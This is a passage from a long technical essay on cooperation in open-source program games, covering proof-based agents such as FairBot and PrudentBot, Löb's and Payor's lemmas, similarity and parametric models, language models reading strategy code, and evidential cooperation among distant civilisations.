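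Such a proof, if it fits, would amount to the formal system proving, in about *k* symbols, that it contains no contradiction shorter than about *k* symbols. Logicians know that a proof of this exists, since checking every short proof is a finite task, but whether one of about that length exists is, as far as Duclaux and colleagues know, an open problem.

They assume that the proof does not fit, so FairBot defects against DBot and also against EBot, where the same problem arises. If the proof does fit, full cooperation is still an equilibrium at high transparency, and populations still reach it. But there is no longer a single threshold at each caution level. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some intervals of low transparency, followed by intervals with none.

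### What the thresholds measure

A transparency of 0.14 gives the players more knowledge than the figure suggests, so the result is less encouraging for distant agents than it seems. Every program is at distance 0 from itself, and no two programs in the library are at distance 0 from each other. The submitted program therefore always has the highest probability in the belief, with no ties, as FairBot and the always-defecting program do in the table above. This means that each program produces a different belief at every transparency above 0, and the players never have undetectable deviations.

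A program that picked the most likely candidate would always identify its opponent. If the library included a program that cooperated only when the most likely candidate was itself, that program could sustain cooperation at a transparency of 0.01, just as the copy-matching program does with the full text. The thresholds come from a rule that adds up probabilities and ignores which candidate stands out. They show how cautious a voting rule can be before cooperation fails, but they don't measure how much an agent must know about its opponent to cooperate.

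In practice, partial knowledge would probably leave several candidate programs tied, such as all those written by one company. If the tied programs include both cooperators and defectors, the map is closer to the blurred one, and more caution does not fix the problem.

Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether an outcome that is stable under one map must remain stable under a more informative one. Extra transparency lets a program react to deviations it would otherwise miss, but it also changes the input on which every program acts.

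### One number for how alike two players are

Agents might find it easier to learn how similar they are than to learn anything specific about each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, studies players whose programs receive a single number, a noisy measure of how differently the two programs make the decision at hand.

In the simplest version, each player submits a threshold. Each program receives the gap between the two thresholds plus its own random noise, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and cooperates if the total is no larger than its player's threshold. If Rose's threshold is ½ and Bill's is ¾, both programs receive ¼ plus noise. Rose's cooperates if its noise is at most ¼, which happens a quarter of the time, and Bill's cooperates if its noise is at most ½, which happens half the time.

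If both submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. To see that this is an equilibrium at the standard payoffs, suppose that Rose lowers her threshold by a small amount *d*. This affects her own cooperation twice, since her threshold is lower and the difference she sees is larger. She now cooperates with probability 1 − 2*d*. Bill's program sees the larger difference too, and cooperates with probability 1 − *d*. On average she gets

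3(1 − *d*) − (1 − 2*d*) = 2 − *d*,

which is less than the 2 she had before. Each percentage point by which Rose cuts her own cooperation costs her half a point of Bill's. In the terms used for responsiveness, that is ½, and the standard payoffs require ⅓. In general, the other side's cooperation has to be worth at least twice what one's own costs.

Mutual defection, where both players set thresholds of 0 or less, is still an equilibrium, and so is any shared threshold between 0 and 1. For example, two players with thresholds of 0.4 each cooperate 40% of the time, and neither gains by changing its threshold alone, even though both would prefer a shared threshold of 1.

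The paper also proves a folk theorem for an even cruder signal, in which the programs see only a 0 or a 1. The signal is designed to be 0 if both players have submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, and a program that sees a 1 punishes the other player. This can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax value, much as the copy-matching program can. The players don't need to read each other's programs, but whoever produces the signal has to read both in full and compare them exactly.

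The paper suggests that a mediator might supply the signal, or that the players might see that their programs came from the same code base. Either way, the signal has to depend on what each player submitted. If it is constant, the only equilibria are those of the original game, consistent with the theorem on undetectable deviations.

This limits how far the model applies to distant civilisations, which would most naturally appeal to likeness. Two civilisations may each have good reason to think that the other is similar in general, because both evolved under the same physical laws and both depend on cooperation at home. But that knowledge doesn't change if one of them quietly decides to let its songs decay. In the model, a player who plans to defect loses the likeness that sustains cooperation, because the difference that Bill's program sees goes up as soon as Rose lowers her threshold.

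Cooperation was also hard to learn. Two neural-network players that started from random points and trained in turn, each to do its best against the other, generally ended in mutual defection. When the players had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents, the same training led to equilibria with partial cooperation.

### Programs that move together

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with numbers that can vary smoothly, like the parameters of a neural network. Each player chooses a number, and a fixed formula converts both numbers into each player's probability of cooperating. If Rose chooses *x* and Bill chooses *y*, she cooperates with probability σ(*x* + γ*y*) and he cooperates with probability σ(*y* + γ*x*). The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives ½ at 0, nearly 1 for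 large positive numbers and nearly 0 for large negative numbers.

The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, Rose's number affects only her own behaviour, and she does best by lowering it. If γ is large, lowering her number also makes Bill much less likely to cooperate.

Todorov and colleagues ask which way each player would move if both started near 0, where both cooperate about half the time, and repeatedly made small selfish adjustments. Write *R* for the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating against a defector. The players move towards cooperation if γ is greater than

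(*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*).

At the standard payoffs this is (3 + 0 − 2 + 1) / (2 + 3 − 0 + 1) = 2/6 = ⅓, the same as the threshold for responsiveness. The thresholds match because a small increase in *x* raises Bill's probability of cooperating by γ times as much as it raises Rose's, so γ serves as the responsiveness.

In their experiments with four games, the value of γ at which players switched to cooperation closely matched the formula. But the formula describes only small steps from the midpoint, so it does not show that cooperation is stable once the players reach it.

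Suppose γ = 0.7, more than twice the threshold at the standard payoffs, and that the players may choose numbers from −5 to 5. If both choose 5, both almost always cooperate and each gets about 2. If Rose then switches to −5, she cooperates with probability σ(−1.5), or about 18%, while Bill still cooperates with probability σ(1.5), or about 82%, because his choice of 5 outweighs her influence on him. She gets 3 × 0.82 − 0.18, or about 2.3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs, where the threshold is 3/7, and found that mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium at γ = 0.7 but was one at γ = 1.5.

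The game fixes the coupling in this model. A player in the program game could submit FairBot or a program that ignores its opponent, but Rose and Bill cannot choose to be unaffected by each other. Todorov and colleagues also tried a version in which the players learned the coupling as well, using a small neural network. The learners reached high joint payoffs when they started with a coupling above the threshold, but did not reliably do so when they started with none. So selfish learning can use a strong enough coupling between two agents, but it often fails to create one.

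The model assumes that each player's behaviour depends on the other's exact number, with no noise or delay. Todorov and colleagues list partial and noisy transparency as future work. For two civilisations, γ would have to stand for the connection between their decisions. They have no causal connection, so on a causal reading γ is 0 and the model predicts mutual defection. On an evidential reading γ might be large, but the formula then only restates how responsive the decisions must be and gives no reason to think they are that responsive.

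### When the whole program is visible but hard to read

A program's knowledge of its opponent can also be partial because of its own limits. It may have the opponent's entire code and still be unsure what that code will do, which for practical purposes puts it in the same position as a program with only an imprecise description of its opponent.

The language models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used to predict the behaviour of 239 strategies were readers of this kind. To check that the models were following the logic and not recognising famous strategies by name, the researchers repeated the test with the comments and class names removed, and again with every name in the code replaced by a random string.

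The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time with or without the class names, and 84% of the time with every name scrambled, so most of its success came from the structure of the code. Weaker models depended heavily on the prompt. Mistral Small was right 40% of the time when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned step by step first. The models did significantly worse on strategies that use random numbers.

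These models were from 2025, and newer ones may well read code better. The question was also easy by the standards of program games. The opponent always cooperated and read no code, so a model never had to work out what a program would do when it and its opponent read each other's code.

If a reader is right 88% of the time, both when its opponent cooperates and when it defects, and acts on its prediction, its responsiveness is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. That is well above ⅓, so imperfect reading would be good enough for cooperation if Bill's errors fell at random on whatever program Rose submitted.

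But Rose chooses her program, and a reader that gets 88% of 239 programs right gets about 29 wrong. If even one of those is a defector that Bill's reader takes for a cooperator, and Rose can identify it, she can submit it and get 3. Average accuracy is the right measure only when the opponent did not write its code with this reader in mind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not test readers against programs selected because the readers get them wrong.

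In one set of repeated games where language models wrote the programs, the programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round. Inspection then fell sharply, and the models mostly adapted to what the opponent had submitted and done in earlier rounds. Players who meet only once have no such history, so they depend entirely on what the code reveals before they act.

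## Cooperation between agents that reason in different logics

A program that searches for proofs has to use some formal system, which its programmer chooses. The cooperating FairBots described earlier both used Peano Arithmetic (PA). Two programmers on Earth might both choose PA out of habit, but two civilisations that developed mathematics separately would share no such habit. FairBots can cooperate without using the same system. If they couldn't, they would be almost as brittle as copy-matching programs. Some more careful programs, however, are sensitive to the opponent's logic.

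### Two systems with a shared core

Suppose that Rose's FairBot searches for proofs in a system S₁ and Bill's searches in S₂. As before, A is "Rose's program cooperates with Bill's", B is "Bill's program cooperates with Rose's", and □φ means "PA proves φ". Similarly, □₁φ means "S₁ proves φ" and □₂φ means "S₂ proves φ". Suppose also that both systems extend PA (they prove everything PA proves) and that PA can verify this from the programs' code. PA then proves each line of the following table.

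| | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □₁B → A, and □₂A → B | Each program cooperates if it finds a proof in its own system |
| 2 | □B → □₁B, and □A → □₂A | Both systems extend PA |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements gives a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 3, 2 and 1 in turn |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem applied to line 4 |

Since S₁ and S₂ prove whatever PA proves, each program's search succeeds if it has enough computing power, and both cooperate.

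Barasz and colleagues point out that any common core can replace PA, provided that Löb's theorem holds for it, that both systems prove whatever it proves, and that the core itself can prove these facts. Outside the core, the two systems may even contradict each other. For example, Rose could use PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, while Bill uses PA with the extra axiom that PA is inconsistent. Bill's system is odd, but by Gödel's second theorem it is consistent if PA is. The two FairBots still cooperate because the whole argument takes place within PA, which both systems include.

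The table still relies on exact code. Line 1 requires knowing which system each program searches, and line 2 requires a full description of that system's axioms. If Bill's program loaded its axioms from a file that Rose's program could not read, there would be no proof of line 2.

Soundness appears nowhere in the table, and Bill's system is in fact unsound, assuming that PA is consistent. He pays for that when he meets a program like this one:

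```
search for a proof in PA that 0 = 1
if there is such a proof: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

This program always defects, because there is no such proof. Bill's system has an axiom implying that such a proof exists, so his FairBot "proves" that the program will cooperate, cooperates with it, and gets −1. Rose's FairBot proves in PA+1 that the program will defect, and gets 0. So players need a shared core to cooperate, but a player needs only a sound system of its own to be safe from defectors.

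### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter proof of cooperation that doesn't need Löb's theorem, which takes some work to prove. Let *x* be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates".

**Payor's lemma.** If PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA proves *x*.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* suggests reading □*x* → *x* as "the group is trustworthy", in the sense that its members would cooperate if they had a proof that everyone cooperates. The lemma's assumption is then that the group cooperates if it can verify that it is trustworthy. The proof has four steps:

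1. The statement *x* → (□*x* → *x*) is true whatever *x* is. PA proves it, so PA also proves that any proof of *x* would yield a proof of □*x* → *x*. In symbols, □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
2. Joining this to the assumption gives □*x* → *x*.
3. PA has now proved □*x* → *x*, so it can also prove that this is provable, which is □(□*x* → *x*).
4. By the assumption, *x* follows.

The argument uses only two rules about provability. If PA proves a statement, PA also proves that the statement is provable, and if an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, counts about 6 lines of logic for this argument, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

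He applies the lemma to three agents with three proof systems, each of which extends PA. Add a third player, Carol, let E be "Rose, Bill and Carol all cooperate", and write □\*φ for "all three systems prove φ". Each player submits this program:

```
search, in this program's own system, for a proof that
    if all three systems prove E, then E is true
if there is such a proof: cooperate
otherwise: defect
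```

If all three searches succeed, everyone cooperates. In symbols, □\*(□\*E → E) → E, which is the assumption of Payor's lemma with □\* in place of □. The two rules hold for □\* because they hold for each of the three systems, so PA proves E and all three players cooperate. The lemma also requires a little less of PA than the table did, since PA only has to check a few finished proofs in each system and doesn't have to prove in general that the three systems extend it.

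A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that the implication "if all three systems prove E, then E is true" also holds when the systems do not prove E. A program that could prove there was no proof of E would therefore cooperate for no good reason. The reply was that this can never happen, because a consistent system cannot prove that it fails to prove something.

That reply works when everyone uses the same system, but it fails when the logics differ. Suppose Rose uses PA+1, Bill uses PA, and Carol submits a program that always defects. PA proves that Carol's program defects, so PA proves that E is false. Rose's system proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that PA does not prove E. Her system then proves that the three systems do not all prove E, which makes the implication true. Her program cooperates and Carol's defects, even though PA and PA+1 are both sound. The theorem gives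 mutual cooperation among three such programs, but a program with a stronger logic than the others can lose to one that always defects.

Rose can protect herself by searching PA+1 for a plain proof of E. Three programs of this kind cooperate, by the same argument as in the table. If the system they search is sound, any program that cooperates is guaranteed that the others do too.

Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, has a two-player condition that also works when the programs reason in different logics, with one adjustment. Rose's program looks for a proof that if her cooperation is provable, then Bill's program will cooperate. When the systems differ, "provable" has to mean provable in Bill's, since his program is the one that acts on the proof. Rose's condition becomes □₁(□₂A → B), and Bill's becomes □₂(□₁B → A). PA proves the tautology A → (□₁B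 → A), so it also proves □₂A → □₂(□₁B → A). Since □₂(□₁B → A) is Bill's condition for cooperating, PA proves □₂A → B. S₁ proves this too, which satisfies Rose's condition, and the same reasoning with the names exchanged satisfies Bill's.

Rose is safe here if S₁ is sound. If her program cooperates, it has found a proof, and PA can verify this. Bill's system therefore proves that she cooperates, and what her program proved then implies that he cooperates too.

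Payor hoped his constructions would cover cases that Löb's theorem does not, but by the end of his post he conceded that the mechanism "really does echo" the theorem. A comment on Critch's post supports this concession. When both players reason in the same system, Payor's program cooperates with exactly the same opponents as FairBot.

### Opponents that prove nothing

A program that runs its opponent does not reason in any logic, so it can easily cooperate with programs that use different ones. The earlier proof that Rose's simulating program cooperates with Bill's FairBot used PA, but every step works in whatever system Bill has chosen, provided that Löb's theorem holds there. Rose does not need to know which system it is, because the same program would cooperate with a FairBot that used PA, PA+1 or the odd system with the false axiom.

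A proof in PA about a program that tosses coins needs some care, since PA is about whole numbers. Oesterheld has the program read a string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0 and otherwise runs its opponent. A proof in PA can then go case by case, without calculating any probabilities.

FairBot, the simulating program and the variant of FairBot that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program will too" all cooperate with one another, and Oesterheld shows that each pair is an equilibrium. This is better evidence of robustness than cooperation between two copies of one program, because different people designed these programs on different principles.

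### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit programs that always cooperate, and they defend this aim with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus could mutate into something much worse but usually doesn't, so it technically cooperates unconditionally with its host, but nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting friends.

PrudentBot tests whether the opponent is willing to defect:

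```
search in PA for a proof that the other program cooperates with this one
search in PA+1 for a proof that the other program defects against
    the program that always defects
if both searches succeed: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

PrudentBot's second search needs PA+1. FairBot defects against the always-defecting program because PA has no proof that this program cooperates, but showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues note that if both searches used the same system, PrudentBot would no longer cooperate with its own copy.

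Now suppose Bill's FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1. It still defects against the always-defecting program, but proving this requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. Rose's PrudentBot therefore finds no proof and defects. Because PA+1 is sound, Bill's FairBot then finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too. If Bill's FairBot had used the weaker system PA, both programs would have cooperated and each player would have got 2 instead of 0.

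Rose can fix this particular case by moving her second search to a higher system and keeping her first in PA. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 does the same for PA+2, and so on.

| Bill's FairBot searches in | PrudentBot's second search in PA+1 | PrudentBot's second search in PA+3 |
|---|---|---|
| PA | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| PA+1 | Both defect | Both cooperate |
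| PA+2 | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| PA+3 | Both defect | Both defect |

According to Barasz and colleagues, reasoning in a higher system lets an agent cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. But whatever level Rose picks, she cannot achieve cooperation with a FairBot at the same level or above.

They also describe an opponent with which many programs besides PrudentBot fail to cooperate. WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+*K* proves that its opponent cooperates and PA+*K* is consistent, where *K* is a number that its programmer picks. PA+*K* is consistent, so in practice WaitFairBot behaves like a FairBot that uses PA+*K*. But proving that WaitFairBot cooperates requires proving that PA+*K* is consistent. The ordinary FairBot can't do this in PA, so it defects. Barasz and colleagues call a program a modal agent if it acts only on what it can prove about the opponent's behaviour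 towards it and towards simpler programs. They state that any modal agent that defects against the always-defecting program fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once *K* is large enough, but they leave out the proof because it had grown too long.

PrudentBot also fails to cooperate with the simulating program, which does not pass the second test because it cooperates with a defector with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes this test to require only a proof that the opponent defects against the always-defecting program with probability at least θ. Both programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, PrudentBot defects, and at the standard payoffs it gets 0.3 on average while the simulating program gets −0.1.

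When both of PrudentBot's searches use the same proof system and the same limit on proof length, whether it cooperates with FairBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the open question about proving that a search fails. Duclaux and colleagues can state both possible answers but cannot determine which is correct.

Another attempt at prudence has a similar weakness. The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* objects that PrudentBot tests what the opponent would do in a game that is not being played. In that game, a real opponent might notice that it was not facing PrudentBot and behave strangely. The post's program considers only what the opponent does in the actual game, and uses two proof systems, one weak and one strong. If the weak system proves that the opponent cooperates, the program defects, because it takes this as a sign that the opponent is easy to exploit. If only the strong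 system proves it, the program cooperates. Two such programs cooperate if each one's strong system can prove that the other's weak search will fail. But a commenter showed that if the weak system is PA, the program and an ordinary FairBot defect against each other. FairBot would have to prove that the weak search finds nothing, which again means proving in PA that PA is consistent.

### FairBot against its mirror image

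Sharing a logic does not guarantee cooperation either. Critch and colleagues' program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection is FairBot's mirror image, since exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of one gives the other. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when the two meet. Duclaux and colleagues show that FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates, whatever limit on proof length the two share. At the standard payoffs FairBot gets 3 and its mirror image −1. Their proof is short:

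1. Their formal system treats the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" exactly alike. Exchanging the two throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. If one exchanges the words in both programs' code, every search succeeds or fails as it did before, so each program's move is reversed.
3. For FairBot and its mirror image, this exchange only makes the programs trade places. It is the same game with the seats swapped, and yet both seats now show the opposite move. The two programs must therefore have played opposite moves to begin with.
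4. FairBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because the system is sound and FairBot is therefore unexploitable.

The mirror image cooperates only because its search finds nothing. To prove that it cooperates, FairBot would have to prove that the search fails, which it doesn't do. Step 1 depends on how Duclaux and colleagues built their system, which has an axiom that the two moves stand for 0 and 1 but leaves open which is which. In a system that writes 1 for "cooperate", exchanging the symbols could change the length of a proof, and the argument would not work without changes.

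Löb's theorem can also make a program always defect. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, the other program defects", and stated that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a long enough search, it defects against everyone. If the program provably defects, the quoted statement is provable too, because it is only false if the program cooperates and the other program doesn't defect. The program would then find that proof and defect. Löb's theorem turns this result, "if it is provable that I defect, I defect", into a proof that the program defects. The proof doesn't depend on the opponent's code, so it applies to every opponent.

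### More than one FairBot

Barasz and colleagues' definition of FairBot, an earlier definition by Slepnev, and Payor's condition all describe the same behaviour. This led the 2026 forum discussion *Is there only one FairBot?* to conjecture that any unexploitable program that cooperates with its own copy must behave like FairBot. The conjecture covers programs that consider only how the opponent plays against them, without test cases like PrudentBot's.

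A commenter who worked on the question with the language model Claude replied that this is true of programs that check only what is provable, and false of programs that also check what is provably provable. The simplest counterexample cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates with its own copy, by Löb's theorem, and with FairBot. It is also unexploitable if PA is sound, because whenever it cooperates, the inner proof exists and its conclusion is true. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program, because PrudentBot needs a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against a defector. For this program, such a proof would have to show that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, which is equivalent to showing that PA+1 is consistent, and PA+1 can't prove that. A FairBot that searches in PA+1 is another counterexample, for the same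 reason.

This is an unreviewed forum comment, but the counterexample is easy to check. It means that "I cooperate if I can prove that you do" does not fully describe an agent. A third agent can treat two agents differently even if both fit that description and would cooperate with each other.

### Guessing the counterpart's logic

The first civilisation does not have the second's code, so it cannot derive line 1 of the table. It could instead add its guess about the second to its own axioms. Let A now be "we preserve the songs" and B "they spare the oceans", and let the guess G be "if PA proves A, then B". Suppose the first civilisation preserves the songs if PA+G, which is PA with G as an extra axiom, proves B.

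1. PA proves that if PA+G proves B, then A.
2. If PA+G proves B, PA can check that proof and so prove A.
3. By G, a proof of A in PA implies B. So PA+G proves "if PA+G proves B, then B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA+G proves B, and the first civilisation preserves its songs.

These steps use no information about the second civilisation except the guess G, so the first preserves its songs whether G is true or false. If G is false, PA+G is unsound, and the first civilisation is in the same position as Bill with his false axiom. FairBot's guarantee against exploitation therefore depends on G being true. Suppose that G is true with probability *g*, and that the second civilisation spoils its oceans if G is false or if the first lets its songs decay. The second civilisation's responsiveness is then *g*, which has to be above 1/3.

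If the second civilisation cooperates whenever its own system proves A, then G holds for any system that extends PA, so the guess does not have to name the system. Not knowing whether the counterpart uses PA, PA+1 or something stronger therefore does not harm a FairBot, but a PrudentBot that guesses one level too low will defect against a counterpart that is willing to cooperate. Strangers also seem more likely to share arithmetic than a policy of cooperating on proof, so most of the doubt about G concerns the policy.

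The second civilisation might not reason by proof at all. If it spares its oceans out of habit, the first gains nothing by preserving the songs, since the oceans are safe anyway. The first civilisation's reasons can also be a problem. In Payor's first construction, Rose's program must never cooperate for reasons that Bill's cannot verify, or Bill's has no proof to act on. A civilisation that preserves its songs simply because it loves them satisfies A, but it gives no proof of A to a counterpart that is waiting for one.

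An agent is more likely to face a counterpart that weighs probabilities than one that searches for proofs, and Löb's theorem is not much help with such a counterpart. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, the theorem fails in theories where an agent assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own beliefs. Payor's lemma looks more promising. Its proof uses a rule that an agent who believes an implication and its first half also believes its second half. This rule fails in general for probabilities, because an agent that is 90% sure of an implication and 90% sure of its first half need be only 80% sure of the second half. But step 1 of the proof applies the rule only to an implication that is certain, so the agent is at least as sure of the second half as of the first.

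*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* conjectures that some version of the lemma holds in many theories of this kind. It bases this on one theorem, which it calls "very limited evidence". The author of the post that claimed to prove such a version has since added a note calling its framing "somewhat confused". In May 2026 the wiki entry *Payor's Lemma* still described the probabilistic version as something that might work out. The agents it describes would have each other's source code.

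## Many possible counterparts instead of one known opponent

So far, FairBot has faced one opponent. Facing several would change little if it met them one at a time and read each one's code, as the programs in Howard's tournament did. Each meeting would be the same two-player game, and FairBot could cooperate with one opponent and defect against the next.

The civilisation with the songs cannot act differently towards different counterparts. It chooses once whether to preserve the songs or let them decay, so it needs the choice that does best on average across every counterpart that might exist.

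### Acting once against a mixture

A counterpart is *responsive* if it spares its oceans when the first civilisation preserves the songs and spoils them otherwise. Other counterparts might always spare their oceans or always spoil them, and there may be no counterpart at all. The table shows the results for two sets of probabilities at the standard payoffs.

| | 40% responsive | 30% responsive |
|---|---|---|
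| Responsive | 40% | 30% |
| Spares its oceans regardless | 20% | 20% |
| Spoils them regardless, or does not exist | 40% | 50% |
| **Preserving the songs gets** | 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 | 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| **Letting them decay gets** | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| **Reading the counterpart first would get** | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Preserving the songs is better by 0.2 in one case and worse by 0.1 in the other. Counterparts that spare their oceans regardless add 0.6 to both options, so they don't affect the comparison. Preserving the songs is better only if more than 1/3 of the probability is on responsive counterparts. This is the earlier condition on responsiveness, averaged over all possible counterparts. Counterparts that would do the opposite of what the first civilisation does offset responsive ones, so 40% responsive with 10% contrary is no better than 30% responsive with none contrary.

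The last row shows the average payoff a program like PrudentBot would get against the same mixture, with 2 from each responsive opponent, 3 from each unconditional cooperator and 0 from the rest. The isolated civilisation averages at least 0.6 less because it cannot inspect its counterparts.

### One act that reaches many

These calculations assume a single counterpart. A large universe may contain many, and one act might matter to all of them. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates this with an adaptation of Hofstadter's experiment in which twenty people each send in one letter, C or D. Sending C raises each other player's payoff by $2, and sending D raises the sender's own by $5. Each player gets $38 if all send C and $5 if all send D, but with the other letters held fixed, a player always gets $5 more by sending D.

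A player who thinks the others reason as she does can ask how many more of them would send C if she did. Three more would bring her $6, which is more than the $5 she gives up by sending C. Since there are 19 others, they only have to be, on average, more than 5/38 (about 13 percentage points) likelier to send C if she does. With 1,000 others receiving the same $2 each, the difference would only have to exceed 0.25 percentage points. Even a faint correlation with enough counterparts would therefore seem to make the civilisations' songs worthwhile.

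In the donation game, each player cares only about her own bank account, so she loses nothing when others make sacrifices. In a large universe, though, many other civilisations would presumably want wild oceans too. If they reason like the first civilisation, they also divert resources from oceans to songs, which the first civilisation counts as a loss. The more agents respond to its choice, the larger this loss becomes.

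### Treutlein's model

Treutlein's model of ECL includes both effects. Each of its *n* players is a civilisation in a part of the universe that the others cannot affect. A player's *type* covers its values and its situation, including what it can do for other types. All players start from the same probability distribution over types, called a common prior, and update on their own type to reach their posterior beliefs. *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that a player of type *t* assigns to any given other player being of type *t*′.

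Two assumptions keep the model simple:

- **Additive utilities.** What a player gets is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's act. This suits someone who wants the greatest total of well-being across the universe. It does not suit someone who cares about average well-being, or who wants one copy of the old songs to survive somewhere and has no use for a second.
- **Anonymity.** Beliefs, payoffs and strategies depend only on a player's type. It makes no difference which part of the universe a song-lover lives in.

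Write *u*(*t*′→*t*) for the value, to type *t*, of what a player of type *t*′ does. The expected utility of a player of type *t* is then

*u*(*t*→*t*) + (*n* − 1) × the sum, over all types *t*′, of *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′→*t*).

The first term is what the player does for itself. The rest is what it expects from the other *n* − 1 players, some of whom share its type. When *n* is large, the first term hardly matters, and a player of type *t* gains from a compromise if

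the sum, over the other types, of *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × (what *t* gains when a player of type *t*′ joins)

is greater than

*p*(*t* | *t*) × (what *t* loses when a player of its own type joins).

Suppose there are two types of player, ocean-lovers who have songs and song-lovers who have oceans, and the usual favours lose the giver 1 and gain the recipient 3. Let *x* be the probability an ocean-lover assigns to another player being a song-lover. The compromise is worthwhile for ocean-lovers if 3*x* > 1 − *x*, which means *x* > 1/4.

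This limit differs from the earlier 1/3 because the relevant costs are different. Against a single counterpart with other values, the ocean-lover bears its own cost of 1 in full. Among a great many players, its own cost is negligible, but the costs to other ocean-lovers are not. With few players, both kinds of cost matter, and *x* has to exceed *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), which is 1/2 with one other player and 0.275 with ten others.

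Treutlein gives an example with the same pattern. Each player can produce either 3 units of value for its own type and none for the other, or 2 for each type, and the two types are equally likely. With one other player, compromise gives a player at most 4, while looking after its own values gives 4.5, so no compromise is possible. With ten others, compromise gives at most 22, against 18.

The condition assumes that the players respond to one another. Treutlein uses Spohn's concept of a *dependency equilibrium*. This is a joint belief about everyone's acts under which each act that a player might take has the best expected result, given that the player takes it. Treutlein proves that a compromise is such an equilibrium if every type does at least as well under it as when each type looks after itself. The proof uses the belief that if one player abandoned the compromise, the others would go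 back to serving their own values, which amounts to full responsiveness. If the players' acts are independent, the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody does anyone a favour. So an agent can use the condition to judge whether trade would be worthwhile among agents who respond to one another, but it needs some other reason to think that they do.

The formula also allows for Drescher's point that favours need not be mutual, since one type might help a second, which helps a third, which helps the first. Oesterheld concludes that an agent should help responsive agents even if they can do nothing for it. The agent therefore doesn't need to find the particular civilisation that would return its favour.

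### Doubt about whether others reason alike

Treutlein first leaves out players who decide quite differently from the agent, then adds them by splitting each type in two. Some players of a type use the same decision procedure as the agent, or an equivalent one, and the rest act independently of the agent. In the condition for gains, each type's probability is then multiplied by the probability that a player of that type reasons like the agent.

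Suppose an ocean-lover thinks that the two types are equally common, and that only one player in ten of either type reasons as it does. The weights fall from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.05 and 0.05. Since 3 × 0.05 is more than 0.05, the compromise is still worthwhile, but only if there are more than ten other players, enough to outweigh the ocean-lover's own cost. If it instead expects 90% of ocean-lovers but only 20% of song-lovers to reason as it does, the weights are 0.45 and 0.1. Since 3 × 0.1 is less than 0.45, it should let the songs decay.

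In a large population, doubt therefore cancels out if it applies equally to everyone, but not if it is greater for those with other values. Dividing the second pair of weights by their total gives a belief in song-lovers of about 0.18, below 1/4. Treutlein shows that such doubts can always be included in the beliefs about types in this way, and he drops the split from the rest of his model. He admits that treating the remaining players as independent is not entirely realistic, since an agent might think some of them are more likely to be uncooperative if it cooperates.

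*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL that Chi Nguyen co-wrote, reaches the same conclusion with different numbers. In its example, there are a million agents, and 10,000 of them share your values. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or cooperate, which divides $3 equally among all million. If you choose an option, each agent who shares your values is 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose it too, and each of the others is 0.1 points more likely. Taking the dollar brings your values an expected $21 or so, nearly all of it from agents who share them. Cooperating brings about $30, of which $29.70 comes from agents who don't share them.

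Taking the dollar would be better if your influence on the others were less than about a third of your influence on those who share your values. The introduction's conclusion that only this ratio matters, and that weaker influence overall would change nothing, holds only for a large enough population. In this example, taking the dollar would also be better if every influence were less than about a tenth of the assumed size.

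The introduction calls the size of the ratio highly contested. Nguyen thinks it is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. An agent presumably resembles those who share its values more than those who do not, so the ratio is probably below 1. The example already uses a ratio of only 1/2.

### The double decrease

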